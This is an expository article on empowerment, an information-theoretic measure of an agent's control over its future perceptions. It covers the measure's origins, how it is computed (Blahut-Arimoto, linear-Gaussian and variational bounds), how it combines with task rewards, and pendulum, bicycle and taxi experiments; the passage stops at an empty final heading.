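# Empowerment as a general-purpose value for states, and how it is combined with task rewards

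## What empowerment measures and why it is called a pseudo-utility

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent could change what it will later perceive by choosing among its actions. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a program that moves a marker about a grid. Empowerment is high when different actions lead to results the agent can easily tell apart, and zero when its actions make no difference it can perceive. Calculating it requires knowing how the world responds to actions, but not what anyone wants from the agent. Researchers therefore use it to give artificial agents a preference among situations when there is no task, and some add it to an existing task.

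### Where the idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. A utility function specifies which situations an adaptive system should prefer, and the paper starts from the complaint that designers have to write and tweak a new one for every system and task. Living organisms partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar. The mechanism is general, but the choice of which variables to regulate and how still had to evolve separately in each lineage.

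Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment*, compares three specific and seemingly unrelated utilities: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Having more of any of these lets its owner do more afterwards. The well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, the high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and the person with money has more options of almost every kind. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed that all these drives share one theme, keeping or gaining control over what happens next, and that a single formula could capture it.

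Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give an everyday example in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They do not reach that answer by comparing whole lives with and without a corkscrew, so Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on some simpler internal stand-in. They describe this stand-in as preparedness and offer empowerment as a way to measure it. These analogies do not show that any animal computes its options. For living things, Salge and colleagues make only the weak claim that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and they concede that the research so far does not settle even that.

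Counting the available actions, as Othello players do, is a poor measure of an agent's control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. A measure based on results also needs a rule for when two results count as different. For example, turning a page with the left hand leaves the same page open as turning it with the right, but feels different. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself perceives. If a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but the patient never perceives any consequence of the firing, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

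### The loop and the Markov decision process

Empowerment is formally defined in terms of the perception-action loop. At each time step, the agent reads its sensors and takes an action. The action changes the rest of the world, and the changed world determines the next sensor reading.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of this loop. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities p(s' | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. It also has a reward R that the agent collects at each step and a discount γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine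 learning in which agents use trial and error to look for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected sum when the agent starts in s and follows that policy.

Computing empowerment requires the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, but not the reward. The formulas below assume that the agent can observe the whole state, so its next perception is the next state.

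### From mutual information to empowerment

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty: with k equally likely outcomes it is log k. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the next state S', starting from state s, it is

I(A; S' | s) = H(S' | s) − H(S' | A, s).

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the next state when the observer does not know which action the agent took, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the difference as a combination of variety and controllability. Empowerment requires both. If every action sent the agent to a random place, the first term would be large, but the second would be just as large, and the mutual information would be zero.

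Plain mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so it is a poor measure of what the agent could do. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it picks uniformly at random, the mutual information is only about 0.056 nats, because the outcome is nearly always the same. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The agent can reach two distinguishable states in both cases, but only the second value reflects that.

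Information theory already has a name for the best achievable figure. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication a sender transmits signals through a channel that may garble them, and the capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information between sent and received signals that any choice of signal frequencies can produce. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent as the sender and its own later perception as the receiver, with the world as the channel between them. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

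E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s).

Here p(a) ranges over all possible ways of mixing the actions. One step is often too short to show anything of interest, so the general definition replaces the single action by a sequence of n actions and the next state by the state n steps later:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s).

The number n is the horizon, and nothing beyond the reach of n actions affects the value. In the original form, the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance. Later papers also define closed-loop versions, in which each action can depend on the states so far.

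When the outcome of every action is certain, the second entropy term is zero and the first is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), an agent in the central cell of a small grid can move up, down, left or right. It has four possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log 4, about 1.39 nats (or 2 bits, with logarithms to base 2). In the infinite grid of *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the agent can also stand still, and it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore 1.61 nats for one step (5 cells) and 4.11 nats for five steps (61 cells).

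Klyubin and colleagues then put a box into this grid and recalculated the five-step values. They used the same formula each time and changed only the dynamics and the sensors. An immovable box blocks some routes, and empowerment near it falls as low as 4.06 nats. A box that the agent can push and see raises the value to as much as 5.40 nats, because the agent's possible final positions combine with several possible positions of the box. If the agent can push the box but has no sensor for it, the value returns to 4.11 nats in every cell.

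Empowerment is defined for a particular state s, and this affects its value. Suppose two rooms have two buttons each, and the left button switches on the light in one room while the right button does so in the other. An agent that starts in a known room can choose between light and dark, so its empowerment is log 2. If the two rooms are equally likely and the calculation ignores which one the agent is in, pressing the left button carries no information about the light, and empowerment is zero. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) develops the state-specific form in general and shows that taking account of the starting situation never lowers empowerment on average. This form also makes it possible to compare states.

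### Having control and exerting it

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the mixture of actions that attains the maximum as a device for scoring a state, with no claim about how anybody will behave there. An empowerment-seeking agent does not follow this mixture. An agent at a crossroads with four open roads has an empowerment of log 4 even if it always takes the north road.

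Under that agent's actual policy, the mutual information between action and outcome is zero because its action never varies. Effective empowerment is this mutual information measured for a particular policy or set of skills, without the maximisation, so it can equal E(s) but never exceed it. A skill is one of several policies indexed by a code z, each meant to lead to recognisably different states. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, explain the difference with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who maximises E(s), which they call potential empowerment, climbs to the summit and stays there, because every trail is open from the top. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment walks down, taking a different trail for each skill.

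Ji and colleagues complain that recent work does not always distinguish the two kinds of empowerment. Most algorithms that learn skills from an information objective maximise the effective kind. The two can differ greatly. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn that an estimate made for an agent's current policy may be a very weak lower bound on what the agent could achieve.

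Empowerment also differs from curiosity and novelty rewards, which an agent gets for visiting states it has rarely seen or predicts badly. Those rewards tend to fade as the agent learns, whereas a familiar state with many controllable outcomes keeps its empowerment. Salge and colleagues therefore regard the two kinds of signal as complements.

### A utility without a goal

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues wrote simply of a utility function. Salge and colleagues use "pseudo-utility" for the number that empowerment assigns to each state of the world. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a later proposal for guiding robots, extends the term to the whole map of these numbers, a "pseudo-utility landscape" over the state space.

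Empowerment resembles a utility function in that it gives every state a value on one scale, so any two states can be compared. An agent can also maximise it, most simply by taking the action whose expected next state has the highest empowerment. Zero on this scale has a natural meaning. If all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it dies or breaks down, its empowerment is then zero, so the designer does not need to add a penalty for dying.

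Empowerment differs from a true utility because its numbers don't represent anybody's preferences. An ordinary utility function is derived from preferences, and a value function V(s) is derived from a reward that a designer wrote down, so changing the reward changes V. Empowerment E(s) is computed from the environment's dynamics, without a reward, so it stays the same when the reward changes. The preferences are then derived from the numbers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that goals are "completely absent" from the definition. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is of any use to the creature.

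The ordering of states also depends on human choices, even though it is derived from the dynamics. A designer has to choose the horizon, the set of actions and what the sensors register, so two designers who agree on every fact about a world can still rank its states differently. The box in the grid shows how much the choice of sensors can matter.

### Why a task reward is still necessary

Klyubin and colleagues summed up the principle in 2005 as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Everything else is no longer equal once someone wants the agent to do a particular task. *Keep Your Options Open* supposes that specific tasks would be added to the general preferences or eventually develop from them.

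E(s) does not identify such a task. In a maze, the place the agent has to reach may well be a dead end, where few moves are open and empowerment is low. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) acknowledges that the designer of a maze task has to state the reward explicitly. It also considers a pendulum that someone wants to hold at a slant, where an empowerment-maximising controller would seek a different position. The paper argues that, if nothing else is specified, balancing a pole upright is the natural task and holding it at an arbitrary angle is an unnatural one. This is partly fair, but designers often want arbitrary things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the objection to a machine that assists a person by maximising the person's empowerment. Such a machine can favour an interface that gives the person broad influence over details irrelevant to their goals, rather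 than one that would let them achieve every goal.

Salge and colleagues hypothesised that high empowerment prepares an agent well for a task that arrives later, and Ji and colleagues have proved a limited version of this. Their result applies to worlds with finitely many states, where the rewards are random and favour no state in advance, and the agent picks the best of its skills after seeing the rewards. Under their scaling of rewards, the agent's expected return is at least about half the effective empowerment of those skills, in nats. This bound does not guarantee that the more empowered of two states is the better place to wait. In one of their examples, a state with two reliable destinations has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, but a lower expected return. The bound no longer holds once the rewards favour particular states. A state can then have arbitrarily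 high empowerment and give almost no help with the task, because without outside information about which states matter, empowerment depends only on how much control a state offers.

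## How the empowerment of a state is calculated

When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the actions can produce. When outcomes are random, two actions may lead to some of the same outcomes, so the calculation has to find the mixture of actions whose results are easiest to tell apart. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method for this in 1972, to find the capacity of communication channels. It is still the standard exact method for calculating empowerment.

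### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm takes as input the transition probabilities p(s' | s, a) for the state s, where a is either one action or a sequence of n actions. An agent that fixes its sequence in advance can treat each sequence as one large action, and s' is then the state after the last action.

1. Give all N actions the same probability, p(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under this mixture: p(s' | s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s' | s, a).
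3. Score each action by how distinctive its outcomes are: d(a) = Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) log [p(s' | s, a) / p(s' | s)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by exp(d(a)), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
5. Recalculate the scores and average them, Σₐ p(a) d(a). This is the current estimate of empowerment. Return to step 4 until the estimate stops changing.

An action scores zero if its outcomes are distributed exactly as in the mixture, and high if it reliably leads to outcomes that the other actions seldom produce. Step 4 makes distinctive actions more common in the mixture, which makes their outcomes less distinctive and lowers their scores, so the process settles. Salge and colleagues note that any starting mixture works if no action has a probability of zero, because multiplying zero always gives zero.

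An example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone, illustrates these steps. An agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them have the same result. In the uniform starting mixture, the shared result has probability 0.99 and the other result 0.01. Each of the 99 equivalent actions scores log(1/0.99), about 0.01, and the last action scores log(1/0.01), about 4.6. After the multiplication in step 4, the 99 actions have a combined weight of 1 and the last action also has a weight of 1, so each result ends up with probability one half. Every action now scores log 2, so the probabilities stop changing and the estimate is 0.69 nats.

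One update was enough here because the outcomes were certain. Mohamed and Rezende prove in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that one update is enough in every deterministic world with finitely many states. The first update gives each sequence a weight inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same place, and later updates change nothing. When outcomes are noisy, the algorithm usually needs many updates.

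### Three states and two actions

Jung and colleagues also work through a small noisy world with three states and two actions, A and D. For each state and horizon, they calculate the mutual information twice, once with all action sequences equally likely and once with the mixture of sequences that maximizes it, which gives the empowerment. The table lists the exponentials of these values in nats, so each entry can be read as an effective number of outcomes, where 1 means no control and 2 means as much control as two perfectly distinguishable outcomes would give.

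| State | Mixture | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | uniform | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| #1 | best | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| #2 | uniform | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| #2 | best | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| #3 | uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| #3 | best | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State #3 is absorbing, so the agent can never leave it. Every action sequence has the same result, so p(s' | s, a) equals p(s' | s), the ratio in step 3 is 1, and every score is log 1 = 0. The scores stay at 0 for any mixture of actions and any longer horizon.

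State #2 shows why the maximisation matters. The agent has two distinct choices there at every horizon, and the best mixture of action sequences always reflects both. Under uniform mixing, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 to 1.14 as the horizon grows, because a growing share of the sequences end in #3. The published figures fit a world in which one action keeps the agent in #2 and the other sends it to #3 permanently. Only one of the 32 five-step sequences would then stay in #2, so uniform mixing would rate #2 almost as low as #3. The best mixture puts half its weight on that one sequence.

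In state #1 the outcomes of the two actions overlap, so the one-step value is 1.71, between no control and full control. At two steps the agent can choose from four action sequences, and the value rises to 2.17, above that of #2. The agent would therefore rank #2 first if it looked one step ahead, but #1 first if it looked two steps ahead.

### The cost of listing every sequence

With |A| actions available at each step, there are N = |A|ⁿ sequences of n steps. The agent on the infinite grid has five actions, so it has 3,125 five-step sequences, which end in only 61 different cells, and almost 10 million ten-step sequences, which end in 221 cells.

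The score in step 3 also compares each sequence with all the others. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states estimates the scores from random samples, and its memory use and computing time per iteration both grow as N² × the number of samples. They applied it to a simulated pendulum with five actions, three steps and 200 samples per sequence, which gives N = 125 and about 3 million terms per iteration for a single state. Five steps would have required almost 2 billion. The number of possible outcomes can be just as large an obstacle in discrete worlds. Mohamed and Rezende point out that an exact calculation has to enumerate every state, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels.

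Some methods look further ahead with the same amount of computation. Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several simulation steps, which extended the horizon without adding sequences but ignored anything the agent could have done by switching actions faster. Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to the value, extends them from the states where they end, and repeats the process. The result resembles empowerment over a long horizon but is not exactly equal to it.

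### Why continuous worlds need noise

Empowerment does not usefully distinguish states when positions, angles and speeds vary continuously and there is no noise. Because a real number has unlimited digits, an agent that could choose an action and read its result with perfect precision could pass itself an unlimited amount of information in one step. Salge and colleagues show that the channel capacity is then infinite. Restricting the agent to a finite list of actions makes the value finite but hardly more informative. Almost any two action sequences end in slightly different places, so each counts as a separate outcome, and nearly every state scores log N, the highest value possible for N sequences.

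Jung and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to their deterministic simulations and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's motors or sensors. Two outcomes then count as different only to the extent that the noise doesn't blur them together. With too little noise, empowerment stays close to its maximum in every state, and with too much, the effects of different actions can't be told apart. Jung and colleagues set the amount of noise, the horizon and the time step by trial and error for each problem, and say they know of no systematic way to do it.

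Dividing the continuum into bins also limits the resolution, but it creates boundaries that don't exist in the world. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it seems more empowered at 1.5, even though the line is the same at both points.

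The Monte Carlo method of Jung and colleagues avoids bins. For each action sequence, it draws random samples of the outcome, calculates how likely every other sequence was to produce each sample, and uses an average over the samples in place of the sum in step 3. The rest of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is unchanged. Calculating the likelihoods requires a model of the dynamics. If none is supplied, Jung and colleagues learn one with Gaussian processes, a regression method that predicts a bell curve instead of a single number, so each prediction includes its uncertainty. They fit one process for each combination of action and state variable, using transitions the agent has already experienced.

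To predict several steps ahead, Jung and colleagues feed the average prediction for one step into the next and ignore its uncertainty. This understates how widely the final outcomes are spread, which makes them look easier to tell apart than they are. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible at the three to five steps they use. In one of their experiments, an empowerment-maximising controller saved a simulated bicycle from falling when it was upright and tipping to one side at a certain speed, but sampling error made it fail when the bicycle was tipping to the other side at the same speed. With more samples it could balance the bicycle in both cases. The method is also slow. Salge and colleagues note that all these calculations had to be done offline, which rules the method out for controlling a robot.

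### The linear-Gaussian channel

A much faster method assumes that, near the current state, the outcome depends on the action in a straight line:

S' = TA + Z,

where A is a vector of continuous actions, T is a matrix and Z is Gaussian noise. Engineers already know how to find the capacity of such a channel, because it also describes radio links with several antennas. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into independent channels, and the capacity is

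E(s) = max over P₁, P₂, … of Σᵢ ½ log(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where Σᵢ Pᵢ ≤ P.

Here gᵢ measures how strongly channel i amplifies the action relative to the noise, and Pᵢ is the share of the total power P that goes to that channel. P limits the average squared size of the actions. Without this limit, the agent could choose actions so far apart that the noise would not blur them together, and the capacity would again be infinite.

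The straight-line assumption loses some of what makes empowerment interesting. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that it turns the abrupt appearance of a new possibility, such as a box that starts to move once the agent touches it, into a gradual change. The designer also has to choose the power limit, and this choice can change which state has more empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a gain of 4 and another has two channels with gains of 1.5 each. With P = 1 the first state has more empowerment, 0.80 nats against 0.56. With P = 10 the second has more, 2.14 against 1.86, because there is now enough power to make good use of both channels. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in their pendulum, where at some settings a high power limit raised the empowerment of the lower resting position so much that the controller left the pendulum hanging.

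Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, no longer assume that outcomes depend linearly on actions, but they still use normal distributions. They assume that a neural network gives the mean and variance of the outcome, and they average over actions and compare distributions with formulas instead of samples. These formulas require the components of the state and of the action to be statistically independent. Karl and colleagues propose a further network to convert real data into independent components, but they did not need it for their only test, a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. In that test, the method correctly gave the upright position the highest value.

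### A lower bound from guessing the action

All the methods so far need the probability of each outcome. Mohamed and Rezende avoid this by turning the question round. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be written as the uncertainty about the action sequence before seeing the result, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S' | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S', s).

Here A is the whole n-step sequence and S' the state it ends in. The second term is hard to calculate exactly, but a neural network q can learn to guess the sequence from the first and last states. Such a network is an inverse dynamics model. Replacing the true probabilities by its guesses can only raise the second term, which gives a variational lower bound:

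I(A; S' | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S', s)].

The gap between the two sides is zero when q matches the true probabilities, and it grows as q becomes less accurate. Suppose two actions lead to two different states and the agent uses them equally often, so the true value is log 2, or 0.69 nats. An untrained q that gives each action a probability of one half yields a bound of log 2 + log ½ = 0. When q gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the bound is 0.59 nats, and it reaches 0.69 only when that probability is 1.

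Training alternates between fitting q to past experience, as an ordinary prediction problem, and adjusting the mixture of sequences so that those q predicts accurately from their results become more frequent. Mohamed and Rezende also train a network to output the estimated empowerment directly from the state. Estimating the bound requires only samples of experience, not the transition probabilities, and the computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

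Mohamed and Rezende checked their variational method against the exact algorithm in rooms with at most 400 states, using a horizon of five. The exact algorithm had the list of states, while the variational method had only 20 × 20 pixel images. Both found the highest empowerment in the same places, such as the centre of a single large room. For an environment of two rooms, they report a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, which would fit estimates that rank the places almost perfectly but are somewhat off in scale. They then applied the method to worlds with flowing lava and pursuing predators, where no exact values were available and the only evidence of accuracy is that the agent behaved sensibly.

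### From action sequences to skills

An agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance is acting in an open loop, because it cannot react to what happens on the way. In a noisy world, calculating empowerment from such sequences understates the agent's control. For example, a driver who had to choose every turn of the wheel before setting off would reach few destinations reliably. Salge and colleagues expected allowing for feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, though they mention an example by Capdepuy in which it raises empowerment.

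Most recent methods replace the sequence by a skill, whose policy π(a | s, z) chooses each action after looking at the current state, while the code z stays the same throughout. In the version that Garg and colleagues use, empowerment becomes

E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S⁺ | s),

where Z is one of K skills, chosen uniformly at random. S⁺ is a state drawn from the agent's future, k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, so there is no sharp horizon and later states simply count for less.

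This form suits reinforcement learning because its algorithms already train policies that react to the state. The lower bound becomes log K + E[log q(z | S⁺, s)], where q predicts the skill instead of the actions. The agent can use log q as a reward, which is high when q can identify the skill from the states the agent reaches. The number of skills also stays at K however long they run, although K skills cannot yield more than log K nats. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with skills, describes two well-known versions. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) predicts the skill from the final state, while DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") uses all the states visited on the way.

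Training is difficult in practice because q and the policy learn from each other's output. If all the skills visit similar states at first, q cannot tell them apart and gives them similar rewards. These rewards give the policy no incentive to separate the skills, so q gets no better data to learn from. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) identifies this as a reason the mutual information can stay low. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes a similar difficulty for the version that uses actions instead of skills. An agent that uses the bound to stabilise itself has to learn an inverse model, an exploratory mixture of actions and the policy it will actually follow.

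A tighter bound is available, but it takes more computation. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) describes Skillset Empowerment as the first method to learn large sets of skills, without a reward, from observations that are both random and high-dimensional. To improve its skills, the method may have to estimate the mutual information separately for thousands of policies, each differing from the current one by a small change to one network parameter.

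### What a wrong estimate does to an objective

Some errors in estimating empowerment are harmless. If the estimate is too low by the same amount in every state, an agent that moves to the most empowered state within reach makes the same choices as it would with the exact values. If the estimate is too low by the same factor in every state, the effect on a weighted bonus βE(s) is the same as choosing a smaller β.

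Errors that vary between states are more serious, and lower bounds usually have them. Suppose the true values of two states are 2.0 and 0.6 nats, but the estimates are 0.5 and 0.6 because q has learned only the second state well. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, yet they rank the worse state higher. An agent that follows them may then stay where its model is accurate, gather more data there and leave the other state underrated. The direction of the error also matters if a designer penalises empowerment to limit a machine's influence. A low estimate would not show that the machine has little control, because a lower bound guarantees only a minimum.

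An estimate can also saturate, meaning that it reaches its maximum in almost every state. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 cells and a horizon so long that the agent can reach every cell from every other, which makes empowerment log 100 everywhere. Saturation also occurs if the sensors record every action the agent has taken, because every action sequence then has a different result. Estimates based on skills can saturate too. Garg and colleagues show that in a deterministic continuous world, the value is γ log K whenever no two skills pass through the same state after the start, even if their paths run almost side by side. The factor γ appears because S⁺ is the starting state with probability 1 − γ, which gives no information about the skill. They add fixed noise to the actions so that their estimator, which learns from recorded data, reflects how far apart the paths are.

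A saturated estimate doesn't distinguish between states, so small errors in the calculation determine where an empowerment-maximising agent goes. When added to a task reward, it gives the same bonus at every step. This changes no decisions in a task that never ends. But if the task ends when the agent succeeds, each further step adds to the total bonus, and a large enough β can give the agent a higher total reward for delaying success.

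## How empowerment ranks states and drives behaviour without a reward

Empowerment gives each state a score, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on those scores. Under the usual rule, the agent looks only one move ahead.

### Scoring states and choosing actions

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani describe two steps. The agent first calculates the empowerment of every state it could reach with its next action, using the capacity-achieving mixture of actions only to obtain the score. It then takes the action whose expected next state scores highest:

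a* = argmax over a of Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) E(s').

Salge and Polani illustrate greedy empowerment maximisation with a cliff. An agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off, because the jump adds an outcome it can bring about. But it won't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back.

Suppose the agent has four moves at the edge, three along the clifftop and one over it. Its empowerment is log 4, about 1.39 nats, and a fence that blocked the fourth move would reduce it to log 3, about 1.10. The action distribution that gives log 4 includes the jump a quarter of the time. But a broken agent at the bottom can do nothing, so that state has zero empowerment and the greedy rule never selects the jump.

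The agent needs an accurate model of what happens beyond the edge, or it may step off by mistake. Noise also changes how states rank. If the agent might slip, Salge and Polani expect it to keep slightly back from the edge, because it can no longer be sure of staying on top.

The greedy rule can leave an agent stuck in a state with mediocre empowerment. Suppose a small room has an empowerment of 1 nat, and its only exit is a corridor with 0.5 nats that leads to a larger room with 2 nats. A greedy agent compares only the small room and the corridor, so it stays in the small room.

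An agent can avoid this trap by treating E(s) as a reward and maximising its discounted sum over time. The best achievable sum from each state satisfies

V_E(s) = E(s) + γ max over a of Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) V_E(s').

This is a Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the values of its successors, so V_E is a true value function for an agent whose reward is empowerment. The greedy rule treats E(s) as a value function too, although it isn't one, and this works only where the best nearby state is on the way to the best distant one. With γ = 0.9, staying in the small room forever has a value of 10, and walking through the corridor to the large room has a value of 17.65. Walking has the higher value for any γ above one third.

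Salge and Polani note that an agent could instead score every state in the world, find the best one and plan a route to it, but that this is infeasible in general. Most early experiments therefore used the greedy rule, and their success depended on how the empowerment values were arranged around the agent.

### The taxi grid

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* shows such an arrangement in the taxi problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. A taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four marked stops. A passenger is either at one of the stops or in the taxi, and wants to go to one of the four stops, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi's six actions are moving in each of the four directions, picking up and dropping off. A fifth of its moves go in a random direction, and picking up or dropping off in the wrong place does nothing.

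Jung, Polani and Stone calculated the three-step empowerment of these states and found values from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Cells in the middle of the grid have higher empowerment than corners because the taxi can go more ways from them. Empowerment also rises at a waiting passenger's stop and at cells up to two moves away, or around the destination once the passenger is in the car. The limit is two moves because the taxi needs its third step to pick up or drop off the passenger.

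These peaks are the subgoals a designer would choose for the taxi, although the calculation includes no fare and no instruction to carry anyone. But the peak at the destination is partly a by-product of the simulation, which returns the taxi to the centre and creates a new passenger after each delivery. Jung and colleagues attribute the larger gain at the destination to this jump.

They did not run an agent in the grid, but expected one to explore it more sensibly than by moving at random. It might not deliver passengers, though. By the reasoning of the cliff example, a greedy taxi that values being able to drop off its passenger may wait at the destination with the passenger still inside.

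### Balancing without instructions

Jung and colleagues ran greedy agents in three simulated control problems. They gave the agents the true dynamics with a little added noise, but no reward.

The simplest example is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to gain energy before it can stand upright. Using three-step empowerment, with steps of 0.2 seconds, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues then gave the task an explicit penalty for every step away from the upright position and calculated the best policy by dynamic programming. The two controllers behaved almost identically. This is a strong result for empowerment, which looks less than a second ahead, whereas dynamic programming has to carry information about the goal back through the whole state space.

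In the second problem, a bicycle moves forward at constant speed and falls if it leans more than 12 degrees. The rider can do nothing to recover a fallen bicycle, so its empowerment is zero. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle leaning up to 10 degrees to either side and tipping at up to 30 degrees per second. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and many of the failures began in states where no rider could have recovered.

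The acrobot, the hardest of the three, resembles a gymnast hanging from a high bar who can exert force only at the hips. With five-step empowerment, it swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Its empowerment was highest in the handstand, though it did not rise at every moment on the way up.

Jung and colleagues did, however, help the acrobot by adding a third action, "balance". Full force in either direction is enough to swing up but not to hold a handstand, so "balance" takes its force from a conventional controller designed for the handstand. The agent had to discover when this action was useful, but someone who already knew the goal had designed it. The extra action may also have made the handstand more attractive, because it gives the agent more distinct choices there. Far from the handstand, "balance" saturates and duplicates one of the other two actions, whereas near the handstand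 it can have an effect of its own.

### Learning the dynamics at the same time

In a further pendulum experiment by Jung and colleagues, the agent learned the dynamics with Gaussian processes instead of knowing them in advance. When the model was very uncertain about an action, the agent scored that action close to log 125 (about 4.83 nats), the highest possible value for its 125 action sequences. As the model improved, the score moved towards the calculated empowerment. The agent therefore tried unfamiliar actions first and later settled on empowering ones.

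Jung and colleagues compared the empowerment agent with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns a model and favours unvisited states, but minimises an explicit cost. RMAX divided the state space into a grid and reached its best performance after 23 episodes of 500 steps on the coarsest grid (size 25) and after 165 on the finest (size 100). The empowerment agent settled after three episodes, and had already found the upright position after about 250 steps. Its final performance was somewhat worse than RMAX's (the paper gives figures of about 56 and 78 for the two), which is unsurprising, since only RMAX was designed to reduce the cost.

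The difference in speed comes partly from the models, because Gaussian processes generalise from a few examples to nearby states, while the grid needs data from every cell. Jung and colleagues did not give RMAX a Gaussian process because the reward is the same everywhere except in a small region around the goal, and the model would soon have predicted, with high confidence, that it was the same everywhere. Empowerment does vary across the state space, which gave the agent a direction to follow long before it reached the goal. This advantage depends on the goal being where empowerment is high, and an agent asked to hold the pendulum at a slant would have learned the wrong behaviour just as quickly.

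### When empowered states are also the desired ones

Jung and colleagues attribute their successes to two properties of the problems. First, all three are survival problems, in which the designer wants the system to stay in a region where it can keep operating. A pendulum, bicycle or acrobot that loses its balance also loses options, so the same actions avoid failure and keep options open. Second, the systems are smooth, meaning that small changes in position or speed have small effects. Empowerment therefore rises gradually towards its peaks, and an agent with a short horizon can detect the increase from some distance away. Jung and colleagues leave open exactly which properties a system needs for this to happen.

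By contrast, a gateway such as a taxi stop opens new possibilities only at one location, so an agent whose horizon does not reach that location gets no indication that the gateway exists.

In a maze where the goal is not yet known, the states with high empowerment are roughly the central ones. Jung and colleagues call the most empowered state the best guess for where to wait, because its expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is approximately the smallest. They compare waiting there to a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty. The argument assumes that all steps count equally and all goals are equally likely, so it would not apply to a goalkeeper who knows that the striker usually shoots left.

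### A method for larger worlds

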